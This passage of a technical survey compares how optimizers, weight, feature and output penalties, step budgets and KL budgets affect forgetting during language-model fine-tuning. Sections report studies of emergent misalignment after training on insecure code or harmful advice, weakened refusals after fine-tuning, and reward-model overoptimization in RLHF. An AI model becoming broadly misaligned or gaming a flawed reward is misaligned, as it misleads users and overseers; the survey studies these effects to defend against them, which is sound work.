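Fine-tuning with AdamW caused less forgetting than fine-tuning with Muon, whether the model had been pretrained with AdamW or Muon. Using Muon instead of AdamW added 0.24 to the loss increase in the AdamW-pretrained model but only 0.02 in the Muon-pretrained one. Zhao and colleagues report an advantage for matching the fine-tuning optimizer to the pretraining optimizer because they subtract each optimizer's average effect before comparing the results. That advantage means that switching to Muon increased forgetting less in the model pretrained with Muon.

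Less forgetting didn't lead to better results on the fine-tuning benchmarks. With each combination at its best learning rate, the AdamW-pretrained model averaged 15.8% after fine-tuning with AdamW and 17.2% with Muon. A developer choosing by these benchmarks would pick Muon, even though it caused more forgetting of the pretraining text when both optimizers used the same learning rate.

### When the longer move forgets less

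Qu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-7B on math and tested it on five commonsense benchmarks. They also used a version of Muon with Polar Express, a more accurate way to equalize an update's singular values. They trained either all the weights or only low-rank adapters. The distances below are relative to Adam's distance in the same type of fine-tuning:

| What trained | Optimizer | Relative L2 distance | Math accuracy | Commonsense loss (points) |
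|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | Adam | 1.00 | 61.7% | 6.7 |
| | Muon | 2.37 | 57.4% | 8.1 |
| | Muon with Polar Express | 2.71 | 57.9% | 9.4 |
| Adapters | Adam | 1.00 | 59.6% | 5.8 |
| | Muon | 0.83 | 59.6% | 6.6 |
| | Muon with Polar Express | 0.91 | 59.2% | 7.1 |

When all the weights trained, Muon moved them farther, learned less math and forgot more. Qu and colleagues emphasize that its cosine distance from the pretrained weights was 5.6 to 7.4 times as large as Adam's on math and code. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two weight vectors. For a small change roughly perpendicular to the original weights, it is proportional to the squared L2 distance:

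$$1-\cos(\theta_0,\theta)\approx\frac{\|\Delta\|_2^2}{2\|\theta_0\|_2^2}.$$

Squaring the L2 ratios for the two versions of Muon on math gives about 5.6 ($2.37^2$) and 7.3 ($2.71^2$), almost exactly the reported cosine ratios. The cosine ratios are much larger than the L2 ratios but therefore add almost no information. Muon's nominal learning rate was five times Adam's on these tasks, which may account for much of the extra distance.

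The adapter results are a better test of whether L2 distance predicts forgetting, because all three optimizers used the same learning rate and produced almost the same gain in math. Adam moved the weights farthest but caused the least forgetting, the opposite of what L2 distance would predict. This reversal may not be reliable, because Adam and ordinary Muon differ in forgetting by only 0.8 points and the results include no measure of variation between runs.

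To focus on forgetting, Qu and colleagues also excluded two benchmarks that improved after math training. Their forgetting scores therefore overstate the overall loss of ability.

### The amount of pretraining data

In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) asked which pretraining optimizer produces a model that can learn a new task with less forgetting. They did nearly 600 pretraining runs, on models with 30 to 600 million parameters, and about 29,000 fine-tuning runs. The Muon-pretrained models had the better tradeoff between learning and forgetting when there was little pretraining data, but with enough data the AdamW-pretrained models did, even though Muon always reached a lower pretraining loss.

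When the models were fine-tuned on a collection of math questions, the ranking of the pretraining optimizers reversed at 320 pretraining tokens per parameter in the smallest model and 10 in the largest. This doesn't show that Muon becomes better or worse for fine-tuning as pretraining data grows. On AdamW-pretrained models, fine-tuning with AdamW consistently beat fine-tuning with Muon. On Muon-pretrained models, neither optimizer consistently won. Zhao and colleagues found a similar asymmetry.

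Li and colleagues link the reversal to how easily a disturbance can change the model's ranking of possible next tokens. Their margin-to-spread ratio is the correct token's raw score minus the average incorrect score, divided by the standard deviation of the incorrect scores. If the correct token scores 10 and the incorrect ones average 0 with a standard deviation of 2, the ratio is 5. A higher ratio generally makes the correct token's rank more robust to random changes in the scores.

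Muon-pretrained models had a higher ratio than AdamW-pretrained models when pretraining data was scarce, but a lower one when it was plentiful. Li and colleagues also prove a similar trend for a linear model that memorizes facts, after one training step and with gradient descent in place of AdamW. The explanation implies that two base models can forget different amounts even when fine-tuning changes their outputs by the same amount, so a limit on function-space distance that is safe for one may be unsafe for the other.

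### Why the results disagree

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, RL caused so little forgetting that differences between optimizers would be hard to see. RL raised pretraining loss by 0.008 to 0.040, while the supervised runs in the table above raised it by 0.36 to 0.73. The supervised runs used less extensively pretrained models, but they also used learning rates 25 to 200 times as high, so the difference in forgetting may come from the size of the updates rather than from anything special about RL.

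The learning rate matters within supervised training too. When Zhao and colleagues continued pretraining on the original data at one fixed rate, matching optimizers gave lower loss, but this advantage disappeared once they tuned the rate for every combination. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem in comparisons between full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters. Adapters appeared to forget less when each method used only its best rate for the new task. But when full fine-tuning could also use lower rates, for every adapter checkpoint, some full fine-tuning checkpoint forgot less and learned at least as much.

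But a poorly chosen learning rate can't fully explain the advantage of matching optimizers. Liu and colleagues still found an advantage after comparing many learning rates, and Li and colleagues found one for AdamW-pretrained models. The advantage seems real in those models, while the evidence for Muon-pretrained models is mixed.

The effect of scale is harder to assess. If the trend Li and colleagues found continues to larger models, a 1.2-billion-parameter model with 20 pretraining tokens per parameter should forget less after pretraining with AdamW than with Muon. In Zhao and colleagues' supervised experiments, however, the Muon-pretrained model forgot less. Those experiments used one learning rate and different fine-tuning data, so they don't directly contradict the trend. In RL, with 160 pretraining tokens per parameter, the Muon-pretrained model forgot more, but its learning rates were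 also higher.

### Reinforcement learning with plain SGD

SGD forgot much more than AdamW in the supervised GPT-2 experiments, but it can match AdamW's performance on the new task in RL. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, trained three language models on math and compared their average accuracy on six tests, with two limits on answer length:

| Model | AdamW, 3K tokens | SGD, 3K tokens | AdamW, 8K tokens | SGD, 8K tokens |
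|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 55.6% | 55.8% | 69.5% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.0% | 48.6% | 58.2% | 56.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.2% | 29.4% | 27.6% | 29.6% |

In a separate coding experiment, SGD beat AdamW by an average of 8.7 percentage points on first attempts with the shorter limit. The two optimizers' math averages are close enough to treat as equal, especially since some of the tests contain few problems.

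SGD changed 0.02% to 0.46% of the weights, while AdamW changed roughly 8% to 13% in similar experiments. Weights with small gradients barely move under SGD, and bfloat16 rounding may hide many of those small movements. SGD also needs a much higher learning rate, which lets the few weights with large gradients move farther. Changing few weights therefore doesn't imply a short L2 distance, and accuracy on math and code can't show whether SGD forgets less than AdamW.

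To explain why RL may not need Adam, Mukherjee and colleagues compared the square root of Adam's running average of squared gradients in RL and supervised training. Its standard deviation across weights was about 22 times as high in supervised training, which they take as a sign that separate step sizes for each weight matter less in RL. But dividing every gradient by 22 would reduce that standard deviation just as much while leaving Adam's steps almost unchanged. A better test would be to compare the standard deviation divided by the mean across weights.

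Their measurement of momentum is more informative. In supervised training, the current gradient pointed in almost the same direction as the running average of earlier gradients, with a cosine similarity of 0.997. In RL, the two were nearly perpendicular, with a similarity of −0.007. This is further evidence that Adam's steps partly cancel in RL.

The low similarity also means that much of each Adam step in RL comes from earlier batches. If successive gradients are unrelated and similar in size, the current gradient contributes only about 19% of the squared length of Adam's running average of gradients at the default momentum setting. Two Adam steps from the same weights on the same batch can then have equal L2 lengths but different effects on the outputs, because their running averages include different earlier gradients.

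## Experiments that penalize movement in weights, features or outputs

Correlations across fine-tuning runs can't show whether a distance causes forgetting. A penalty tests this more directly. The experimenter adds a distance $D$ from the original model to the training loss,

$$L(\theta)+\lambda\,D(\theta,\theta_0),$$

and raises the strength $\lambda$ to hold that distance down. If the model then keeps its old abilities while learning the new task equally well, either the distance matters or something that changes with it does.

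A null result is informative only if the penalty was strong enough to reduce the distance. But a model that learns nothing new usually doesn't forget anything either, so less forgetting proves little if the penalty is so strong that the model can't learn the new task.

### Penalties on weights

Li, Grandvalet and Davoine introduced the simplest weight penalty, L2-SP, in 2018. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) multiplies each term by a factor $F_i$:

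$$\text{L2-SP: } \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2, \qquad \text{EWC: } \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2.$$

$F_i$ is the weight's diagonal entry in the Fisher matrix, computed on data from the old task. Suppose it is 100 for one weight and 0.01 for another, and $\lambda=1$. The L2-SP penalty for moving either weight by 0.1 is 0.005, while the EWC penalty is 0.5 for the first and 0.00005 for the second. For small changes, and ignoring interactions between weights, the EWC penalty approximates the KL on the old task. EWC is therefore closer to a behavioral penalty than it appears from its formula.

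EWC needs data from the old task, but when that task is pretraining, developers who fine-tune someone else's model often don't have it. Li and colleagues pretrained their own models, so they could estimate $F$ from 100 batches of text similar to the pretraining data. *Beyond Static Models*, a 2026 survey, finds that language-model researchers seldom rely on weight penalties alone, partly because low-rank adapters already restrict what training can change.

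Adapters also complicate the penalty. In *When Synthetic Data Hurts* (2026), the L2 penalty keeps the adapter's parameters near their initial values. An adapter's update is the product of two factors, one of which usually starts at zero. Moving only the other factor therefore incurs a penalty without changing the model.

### Hard limits on distance

A hard limit lets the weights move freely up to a set distance and no farther. Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020), in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning*, compared hard limits with penalties in two norms. One was the Frobenius norm and the other was the maximum absolute row sum,

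$$\|\Delta W\|_{\text{row}}=\max_j\sum_i|\Delta W_{ji}|.$$

The maximum absolute row sum norm of the weight change $\Delta W$ is the most that $\Delta W$ can change any single output of a layer when no input entry exceeds 1 in absolute value. If the rows of $\Delta W$ are (0.1, −0.2) and (0.05, 0.05), the norm is 0.3.

They chose this norm because of a bound on how much worse a network can perform on new examples than on its training examples. Let $D_j$ limit how far layer $j$ moves, $B_j$ limit the norm of its weights, and $m$ be the number of training examples. The main term in the bound is proportional to

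$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\Big(\sum_j\frac{D_j}{B_j}\Big)\prod_j 2B_j.$$

The corresponding bound for the Frobenius norm has extra factors that grow with layer width. On a small network, the row-sum bound was tighter by orders of magnitude, though still too loose to guarantee useful accuracy.

After every training step, the method checks whether the Frobenius norm of each layer's total change exceeds a limit $\gamma$. If it does, the method scales the whole change down until its norm is $\gamma$. With a limit of 0.5, for example, a change of norm 2 shrinks to a quarter of its size. For the row-sum norm, the method shrinks each row separately.

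Gouk and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-101, an image classifier, on seven datasets:

| Method | Accuracy, aircraft | Average accuracy, seven datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 51.8% | 71.4% |
| Row-sum penalty | 58.5% | 73.7% |
| L2-SP | 60.2% | 77.1% |
| Feature penalty (DELTA) | 60.4% | 77.6% |
| Label smoothing | 60.9% | 78.1% |
| Frobenius limit | 69.6% | 79.8% |
| Row-sum limit | 72.0% | 80.9% |

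Hard limits on distance worked better than penalties in both norms. The row-sum norm was the better of the two for limits but the worse for penalties, so how a method restricts distance can matter as much as which norm it uses. The row-sum penalty may have done worse because its gradient usually acts on only one row of each matrix at a time.

All of these accuracies are for the new task, so they show that staying near the pretrained weights can reduce overfitting, but they don't measure forgetting. Label smoothing, which trains toward slightly less certain labels and doesn't penalize distance, did better than L2-SP on this network. Very loose limits lowered accuracy only slightly, which Gouk and colleagues think is because early stopping already restricted the model.

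### Function space

The L2 penalty for a given weight movement is the same throughout training, but the effect of that movement on the outputs can change. Benjamin and colleagues measured this effect in an image classifier trained from random weights with SGD. The change in the outputs per unit of weight movement was largest early in training, then fell and leveled off around epoch 60, when the test error stopped improving.

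For most of training, epochs with larger weight movements had smaller output changes. Distance from the starting weights was a better guide because it rose with output change, but that relationship shifted as training continued. A fine-tuned model starts from trained weights, so its early steps may not have the same outsized effect on outputs.

Their alternative is to penalize the change in outputs on $n$ stored examples from earlier tasks:

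$$L(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|f_\theta(x_i)-f_{\theta_0}(x_i)|^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

A small network learned eight versions of a digit-recognition task in sequence, each with the pixels scrambled in a different order, and 1,024 old examples were kept. The penalty preserved accuracy on the first version better than EWC did. It also beat retraining on the same stored examples, so the advantage came from how the method used those examples, not just from having them.

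Synaptic Intelligence, which penalizes weight movement according to how much each weight contributed to earlier learning, did even better than the function-space penalty. The function-space penalty also had an advantage, because Benjamin and colleagues tuned its strength for this experiment but used published settings for EWC and Synaptic Intelligence.

### Learning without Forgetting

Li and Hoiem's Learning without Forgetting needs no old examples. It penalizes changes in the model's outputs on the new task's own inputs. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, apply it to language models with the loss

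$$L(\theta)+\lambda\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}^{(\tau)}\,\|\,\pi_\theta^{(\tau)}\big),$$

averaged over the tokens of the training batch. The superscript means that both models' raw scores are divided by a temperature $\tau$ before conversion to probabilities. This is a forward KL, but $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is a copy of the model after one epoch of training on questions it could already answer. That epoch teaches it the answer format, so the penalty doesn't resist learning the format.

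It may seem that a penalty on the training inputs would also prevent the model from learning new facts. For $\tau=1$, both parts of the loss are cross-entropies, apart from a constant, so the best prediction for a token is a weighted average:

$$\pi_\theta=\frac{\text{label}+\lambda\,\pi_{\text{old}}}{1+\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda=1$, the new answer gets a probability of at least one half. Kaplan and colleagues use $\lambda=1$ and $\tau=0.5$. With these settings, the new answer would still be the most probable, at about 0.63, even if the old model were certain of a different answer.

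In one experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B was fine-tuned on 8,000 facts it could already recall and 8,000 it couldn't, then tested on other facts it could recall before fine-tuning. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on those held-out facts peaked at 93%, then fell to 78%. With the output penalty, it ended at 91%, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as with ordinary fine-tuning, a gap of less than 1.5 percentage points. With L2 penalties, EWC, low-rank adapters or weight decay, accuracy on the held-out facts ended between 78% and 84%.

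This result is the clearest evidence here from language models for penalizing outputs instead of weights. EWC was at some disadvantage because Kaplan and colleagues had to estimate its Fisher matrix from known facts instead of pretraining data. The output penalty may also have reduced weight movement, so the result supports the method but doesn't prove that KL alone explains it.

The held-out facts also resembled the training data, because they concerned the same kinds of relation, such as countries and their capitals. In a separate experiment, new facts about invented but realistic names caused forgetting, whereas up to a million facts about random identifiers caused almost none. This fits the idea that forgetting depends on how much the new inputs overlap with the old ones.

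Penalizing output changes on the training data may do less to preserve abilities that are less closely related to that data. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) penalized reverse KL divergence from the base model while fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on financial or science questions, and measured retention on five benchmarks that included coding and instruction following. Weak penalties left forgetting almost unchanged, and stronger ones could reduce learning without restoring the lost abilities. Restricting weight updates to a chosen subspace worked more consistently. Compared with Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, this one tested abilities farther from the training task and used a different KL direction and reference model. Any of these differences could explain why the results disagree.

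### Penalties against emergent misalignment

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether penalties can stop narrow harmful training from causing broad misbehavior. They compared a KL penalty toward the original model with a feature penalty called LDIFS,

$$L(\theta)+\lambda\,\|h_\theta-h_{\theta_0}\|_2^2,$$

where $h$ joins the activations from every fifth layer at all token positions. Both penalties used the fine-tuning data as their probe.

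They trained low-rank adapters for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code or on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. An AI judge then scored answers to general questions and to questions from the training domain. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers:

| Training data | General: no penalty | General: KL | General: features | In-domain: no penalty | In-domain: KL | In-domain: features |
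|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 51.6 | 25.7 | 53.0 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 26.8 | 22.7 | 8.7 | 22.0 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 20.2 | 51.7 | 35.8 | 51.3 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 24.4 | 16.8 | 6.6 | 17.7 |

The KL penalty removed over 90% of the general misalignment but also much of the in-domain behavior that the model learned from the data. That behavior is harmful here, but it stands in for whatever a customer wants a model to learn. Results on a 32-billion-parameter model were similar. On legal advice, for example, general misalignment fell from 40.8% to 5.8% and in-domain misalignment from 31.3% to 7.7%.

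The strength of the penalty determined how well it separated broad from narrow changes:

| KL strength, medical advice | General misalignment | In-domain misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| 0.01 | 15.4% | 53.4% |
| 0.03 | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.0% | 0.8% |

At a strength of 0.03, the penalty halved general misalignment with no loss of in-domain learning. The same strength had a larger effect on insecure code, reducing general misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5% while in-domain misalignment stayed at 50.2%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the consistent pattern suggests that general misalignment is easier to suppress than in-domain misalignment.

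The feature penalty's failure is less informative. Raising its strength a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1.0, hardly changed either kind of misalignment, so it was probably too weak to limit how far the activations moved. Nadaf did prevent broad misalignment by removing a small set of directions from the activations, which suggests that some features matter a great deal. A penalty applied equally to every direction may not restrict those few enough.

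### The cost to harmless learning

Kaczér and colleagues also tested the penalties on harmless tasks, including arithmetic with redefined operators, for example with plus and times swapped so that 4 + 2 equals 8. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model solved 30% to 38% of these problems. With a KL penalty of strength 0.1, it solved between 0% and 1%, no more than before training.

A penalty weight of 0.1 can still let the model give correct answers high probability. If the task loss and a forward KL average over the same tokens, the weighted-average formula gives each correct token a probability of at least 1/1.1, or 0.91. With a reverse KL, a correct token that had a probability of 0.0001 under the base model could reach about 0.89. The penalty may instead have slowed learning too much for a single pass through the data.

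The KL penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, which the base model couldn't answer at all. The trained model scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, accuracy was 90.7% without a penalty, 87.7% with a penalty of 0.1, and 61.3% with a penalty of 1.0, which is below the model's 66.3% before training. The same penalty strength can therefore be harmless on one unfamiliar task and prevent learning on another.

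Kaczér and colleagues avoided much of this conflict by mixing in ordinary instruction-following examples equal to 5% of the fine-tuning data. They chose examples to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did. This reduced general misalignment by an average of 94%, with little effect on in-domain learning or the redefined arithmetic. However, the model gave more incoherent answers than it did with the KL penalty.

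### When the broad change is shorter

Kaczér and colleagues describe a 2026 result by Soligo, Turner and colleagues that counts against relying on weight distance. The weight change that made a model generally misaligned had a smaller norm than the one that made it misaligned only in the training domain, and it was also more stable. A KL penalty suppressed general misalignment, but it returned after a little training without the penalty.

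A linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose every question has a feature with value 2, and medical questions also have a second feature with value 1. The output measures how strongly the model favors harmful advice, and fine-tuning must raise it by 1 on medical questions:

| Weight change | L2 length | Change on medical questions | Change on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.2), by gradient descent | 0.45 | 1 | 0.80 |
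| (0.33, 0.33), by sign descent | 0.47 | 1 | 0.67 |
| (0, 1), narrow | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |

The narrow change is more than twice as long as the other two because it can't use the large shared feature. As in the earlier spillover example, an L2 penalty or early stopping shrinks the effects on medical and other questions by the same proportion, so the effect on other questions stays at 80% of the effect on medical ones. Penalizing movement in the output on other questions would instead favor the narrow change.

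The narrow solution can also disappear once the penalty is removed. With a cross-entropy loss, training keeps raising the score on medical questions even when the model already answers them correctly. Without the penalty, each gradient step adds a multiple of (2, 1) to the weights, and the broad effect returns.

If real models behave like this, the fine-tuned model closer to its base in L2 distance may be the more broadly misaligned one. A fair comparison of norms requires models that have learned the narrow task equally well, because less training makes almost any change smaller. Changing the course of training may not be enough to find the narrow solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset and found no strong runs that were better aligned in general at a similar or lower training loss.

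### Memory, computation and probe data

L2-SP needs a copy of the original weights, which takes 14 GB for a model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each. EWC needs another 14 GB for $F$. With low-rank adapters, the original weights stay frozen in memory, so L2-SP needs no extra copy.

An output penalty can use stored outputs or run the original model again. Stored outputs take little space for an image classifier with ten classes, but for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000, a thousand passages of a thousand tokens each would require 50 billion probabilities, or about 100 GB. Running the original model again is usually easier. With adapters, this only means switching the adapter off for a second forward pass. Kaczér and colleagues call the added computation negligible. They estimate elsewhere that fine-tuning takes nine times as much computation as a forward pass, so the extra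 pass would add about 11%.

Choosing the probe data is harder. A KL penalty on the fine-tuning data limits the intended change as well as the unintended one, while a penalty on general prompts preserves only the behavior those prompts elicit. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) offer one way to choose, based on comparing the original model's activations on test prompts with its activations on the harmful training data. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data tended to draw more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 model-dataset combinations.

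The harm scores are averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so the correlation would probably be weaker for individual prompts. Still, a developer could use these activations to find vulnerable prompts before training and include those prompts in the probe.

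## Stopping by step count, weight norm or KL budget

A developer who wants to stop fine-tuning before a model drifts too far has to choose a quantity to limit. Counting steps costs nothing, while tracking behavior means running both the original and the current model on a set of prompts. Each rule also leaves some kinds of change unchecked:

| Stopping rule | What it limits | What to measure during training | What it can miss |
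|---|---|---|---|
| Step budget | Under Adam, roughly the largest change in any single weight | Steps and learning rates | Fast forgetting within the allowed steps |
| Cap on L2 or spectral distance | The total movement of the weights, or the most that each matrix's change can alter a layer's output | Current and original weights | A short move in a sensitive direction |
| Cap on function-space distance | The average squared change in outputs on the probe | Both models' outputs on fixed inputs | Rare outputs, and inputs outside the probe |
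| Cap on KL | The average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities | Both models' probabilities, often on newly sampled answers | Large changes on rare prompts |

### Step budgets and the forgetting law

In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Kalajdzievski (2024) doubts that early stopping avoids forgetting. Kalajdzievski trained low-rank adapters of six sizes for Llama 2 7B chat, for 260 steps each, on either instruction-following examples or 100 recent news articles. The measure of forgetting was how poorly the fine-tuned model predicted the base model's next-token choices on Wikipedia text.

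For $P$ trained parameters and $N$ steps, the fitted law has the form

$$\text{forgetting}=s-c\left[\left(\frac{a}{P}\right)^{\alpha}+\left(\frac{b}{N}\right)^{\beta}\right]^{\rho},$$

where the other letters are constants fitted separately for each dataset. Forgetting rises with more steps or more trained parameters, but more and more slowly. The law accounts for 96% of the variation on the instruction data and 98% on the news.

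Forgetting rose almost linearly as fine-tuning loss fell, and at a given loss the number of trained parameters made little difference. Lowering the loss by 0.1 added about 0.17 to forgetting on the instruction data and 0.11 on the news. Stopping earlier therefore reduces forgetting, but the model also learns less. The result covers only one base model and one fine-tuning method, so other methods may offer a better tradeoff.

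Benchmark accuracy can hide much of the change. After 200 steps on the instruction data, accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the tuned model gave the same answer as the base model on just 67.2% of them. On some of the other 32.8%, one wrong answer may have replaced another. If that never happened, about 17% of the questions went from right to wrong and about 15% went from wrong to right.

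The same kind of training also weakened refusals. The model refused 32 of 50 harmful instructions before fine-tuning, 24 after training on news, and 16 after training on the instruction data.

### Later evidence on step counts

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) count right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes separately and subtract the number expected from guessing. By their formula, guessing accounts for about 7 percentage points of right-to-wrong changes on a four-choice test with the accuracies above. They compared almost 30 fine-tuned models with their starting points on 12 benchmarks and generally found low to moderate forgetting, less than earlier studies had suggested. Substantial training can therefore leave most of a model's knowledge accessible.

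Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, tested traditional early stopping. They fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text and kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out fine-tuning data. The loss on pretraining text typically rose throughout the run, so the best checkpoint for the new task was already worse than the original model on pretraining text.

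Mixing in pretraining data helped more. Their law for the pretraining loss after fine-tuning is

$$L_{\text{pt}}=L_{\text{pt}}^0+\frac{A\,D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)N\big)^{\alpha}}+E,$$

where $L_{\text{pt}}^0$ is the loss before fine-tuning, $D$ is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, $N$ is now the number of parameters in the model and $p$ is the share of pretraining data in the mixture. With their fitted constants, setting $p$ to 1% cuts the middle term by about half for Wikipedia and 96% for mathematics. These runs also took more steps to reach their best checkpoint, so a longer run can forget less than a shorter one.

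Fewer steps can even be worse within a single run. *LongReD* (2025) changed how Llama-3-8B represents word positions, then trained it to handle longer texts. It reports that performance on short texts recovered within about 32 steps and then gradually declined, so stopping at the first step would have left the model damaged by the position change.

A step budget chosen for one base model may also fail on another. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) describes earlier findings that longer pretraining makes models forget more in later fine-tuning.

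The optimizer's settings also affect how much a model forgets over the same number of steps. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) traces much of the forgetting to the output embeddings of tokens that never appear in the fine-tuning data. A token's output embedding is the set of weights that produces its raw score. Raising Adam's $\varepsilon$ only for the output layer removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting in seven stable configurations, without reducing learning on the new data.

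A likely reason is that absent tokens receive small but persistent gradients that lower their probabilities, and Adam turns those gradients into nearly full-sized steps. A larger $\varepsilon$ keeps the steps small. Editing the affected embeddings after training reversed less than 5% of the forgetting, so this fix has to be applied during training.

### Caps on weight distance

A cap on L2 distance requires the original weights but no prompts. With low-rank adapters, the calculation is cheap. If the weight change is $BA$, then

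$$\|BA\|_F^2=\mathrm{tr}\big[(B^\top B)(AA^\top)\big].$$

At rank 8, both matrices in brackets are only 8 by 8, so there is no need to form the full weight change. The largest eigenvalue of their product is the square of the weight change's spectral norm.

A cap on the spectral norm of the change to a layer's weights limits how far the layer's output can move for a given input. If the cap is 0.01 and the input has Euclidean length 50, the output moves by at most 0.5. Later layers can enlarge or cancel this effect.

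A cap on weight change can stop different runs depending on which norm it uses. In the earlier reinforcement-learning comparison on Qwen3-4B, an average Frobenius cap of 0.1 would have stopped only the Muon run, and an average spectral cap of 0.01 only the AdamW run. Yet average scores on unrelated benchmarks changed by almost the same amount in both runs.

A limit on how far the weights move can fail to prevent a harmful change, because making a model broadly misaligned can take a smaller weight change than making it misbehave only on a narrow subject.

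### Caps on function-space distance

To apply a function-space cap, a developer runs the current model on a fixed probe text every few training steps and compares its outputs with the original model's. Using the same text each time makes checkpoints easy to compare, but it doesn't show how the model behaves once its own earlier words have made an answer unlike the probe text.

Squaring also shrinks changes in rare outputs to almost nothing. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in a thousand and lowers the probability of a single harmless answer by the same amount. The squared distance is only about 0.000002, but over a million conversations the model would give the harmful answer about a thousand times instead of once. Reverse KL is more sensitive to this change but still small, at about 0.006 nats.

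### KL budgets and the true reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually trains a model against a reward model that predicts which answers people prefer. Because the predictions are imperfect, the trained model can learn to earn high scores with answers that people don't like, which is called overoptimization.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured overoptimization by using a six-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgment. They called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices, then optimized language models against the proxies.

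As reverse KL from the initial model grew, the proxy reward kept rising, but the gold reward rose and then fell. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, these curves fit the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

Best-of-$n$ means sampling $n$ answers and keeping the one the proxy scores highest. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Setting the derivatives to zero gives a best distance of $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-$n$ and $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for RL. For best-of-$n$, going to twice the best distance takes four times the KL, and the formula then gives no gain over the initial model.

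In these experiments, a KL penalty acted much like early stopping. Changing its strength changed the KL at which a run settled, but runs with the same KL had about the same gold reward. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL without any measurable gain in gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that the result could depend heavily on training settings. The experiments measured reward rather than forgetting, so the result doesn't conflict with the supervised experiments in which output penalties preserved old knowledge better than other methods.

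Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of RL steps, so doubling the steps used about four times as much of the KL budget.

### Later tests of KL budgets

Some methods learn directly from preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the RL curve also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold reward. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not remove the overoptimization.

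Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how large the KL budget should be for a given amount of preference data. In their simplified model, every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. A KL budget of $K$ and $M$ comparisons can then raise the average reward by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ln(1+2qM)\}},$$

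where $q$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a typical prompt. The square root comes from an inequality that limits the gain to $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. The tightest limit is at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Doubling the possible gain therefore takes four times the KL.

Adding preference data helps much less, because the useful KL budget grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons raises it by about 2.3 nats. Aouad and colleagues tested this formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. It accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation. The bound gives the point where gains must level off, but not how fast the true reward falls after that.

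The choice of reference model for the KL also matters. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), gradually weakening the KL penalty worked better than keeping it fixed, and periodically resetting the reference model worked better still. After a reset, a small KL from the reference no longer means a small KL from the original model, so a developer who wants to preserve the original model's abilities has to track both.

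*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) raises the more basic objection that a tighter KL limit still leaves the model maximizing a flawed reward. It recommends correcting the reward and points to recent large RL runs that omit the KL penalty.

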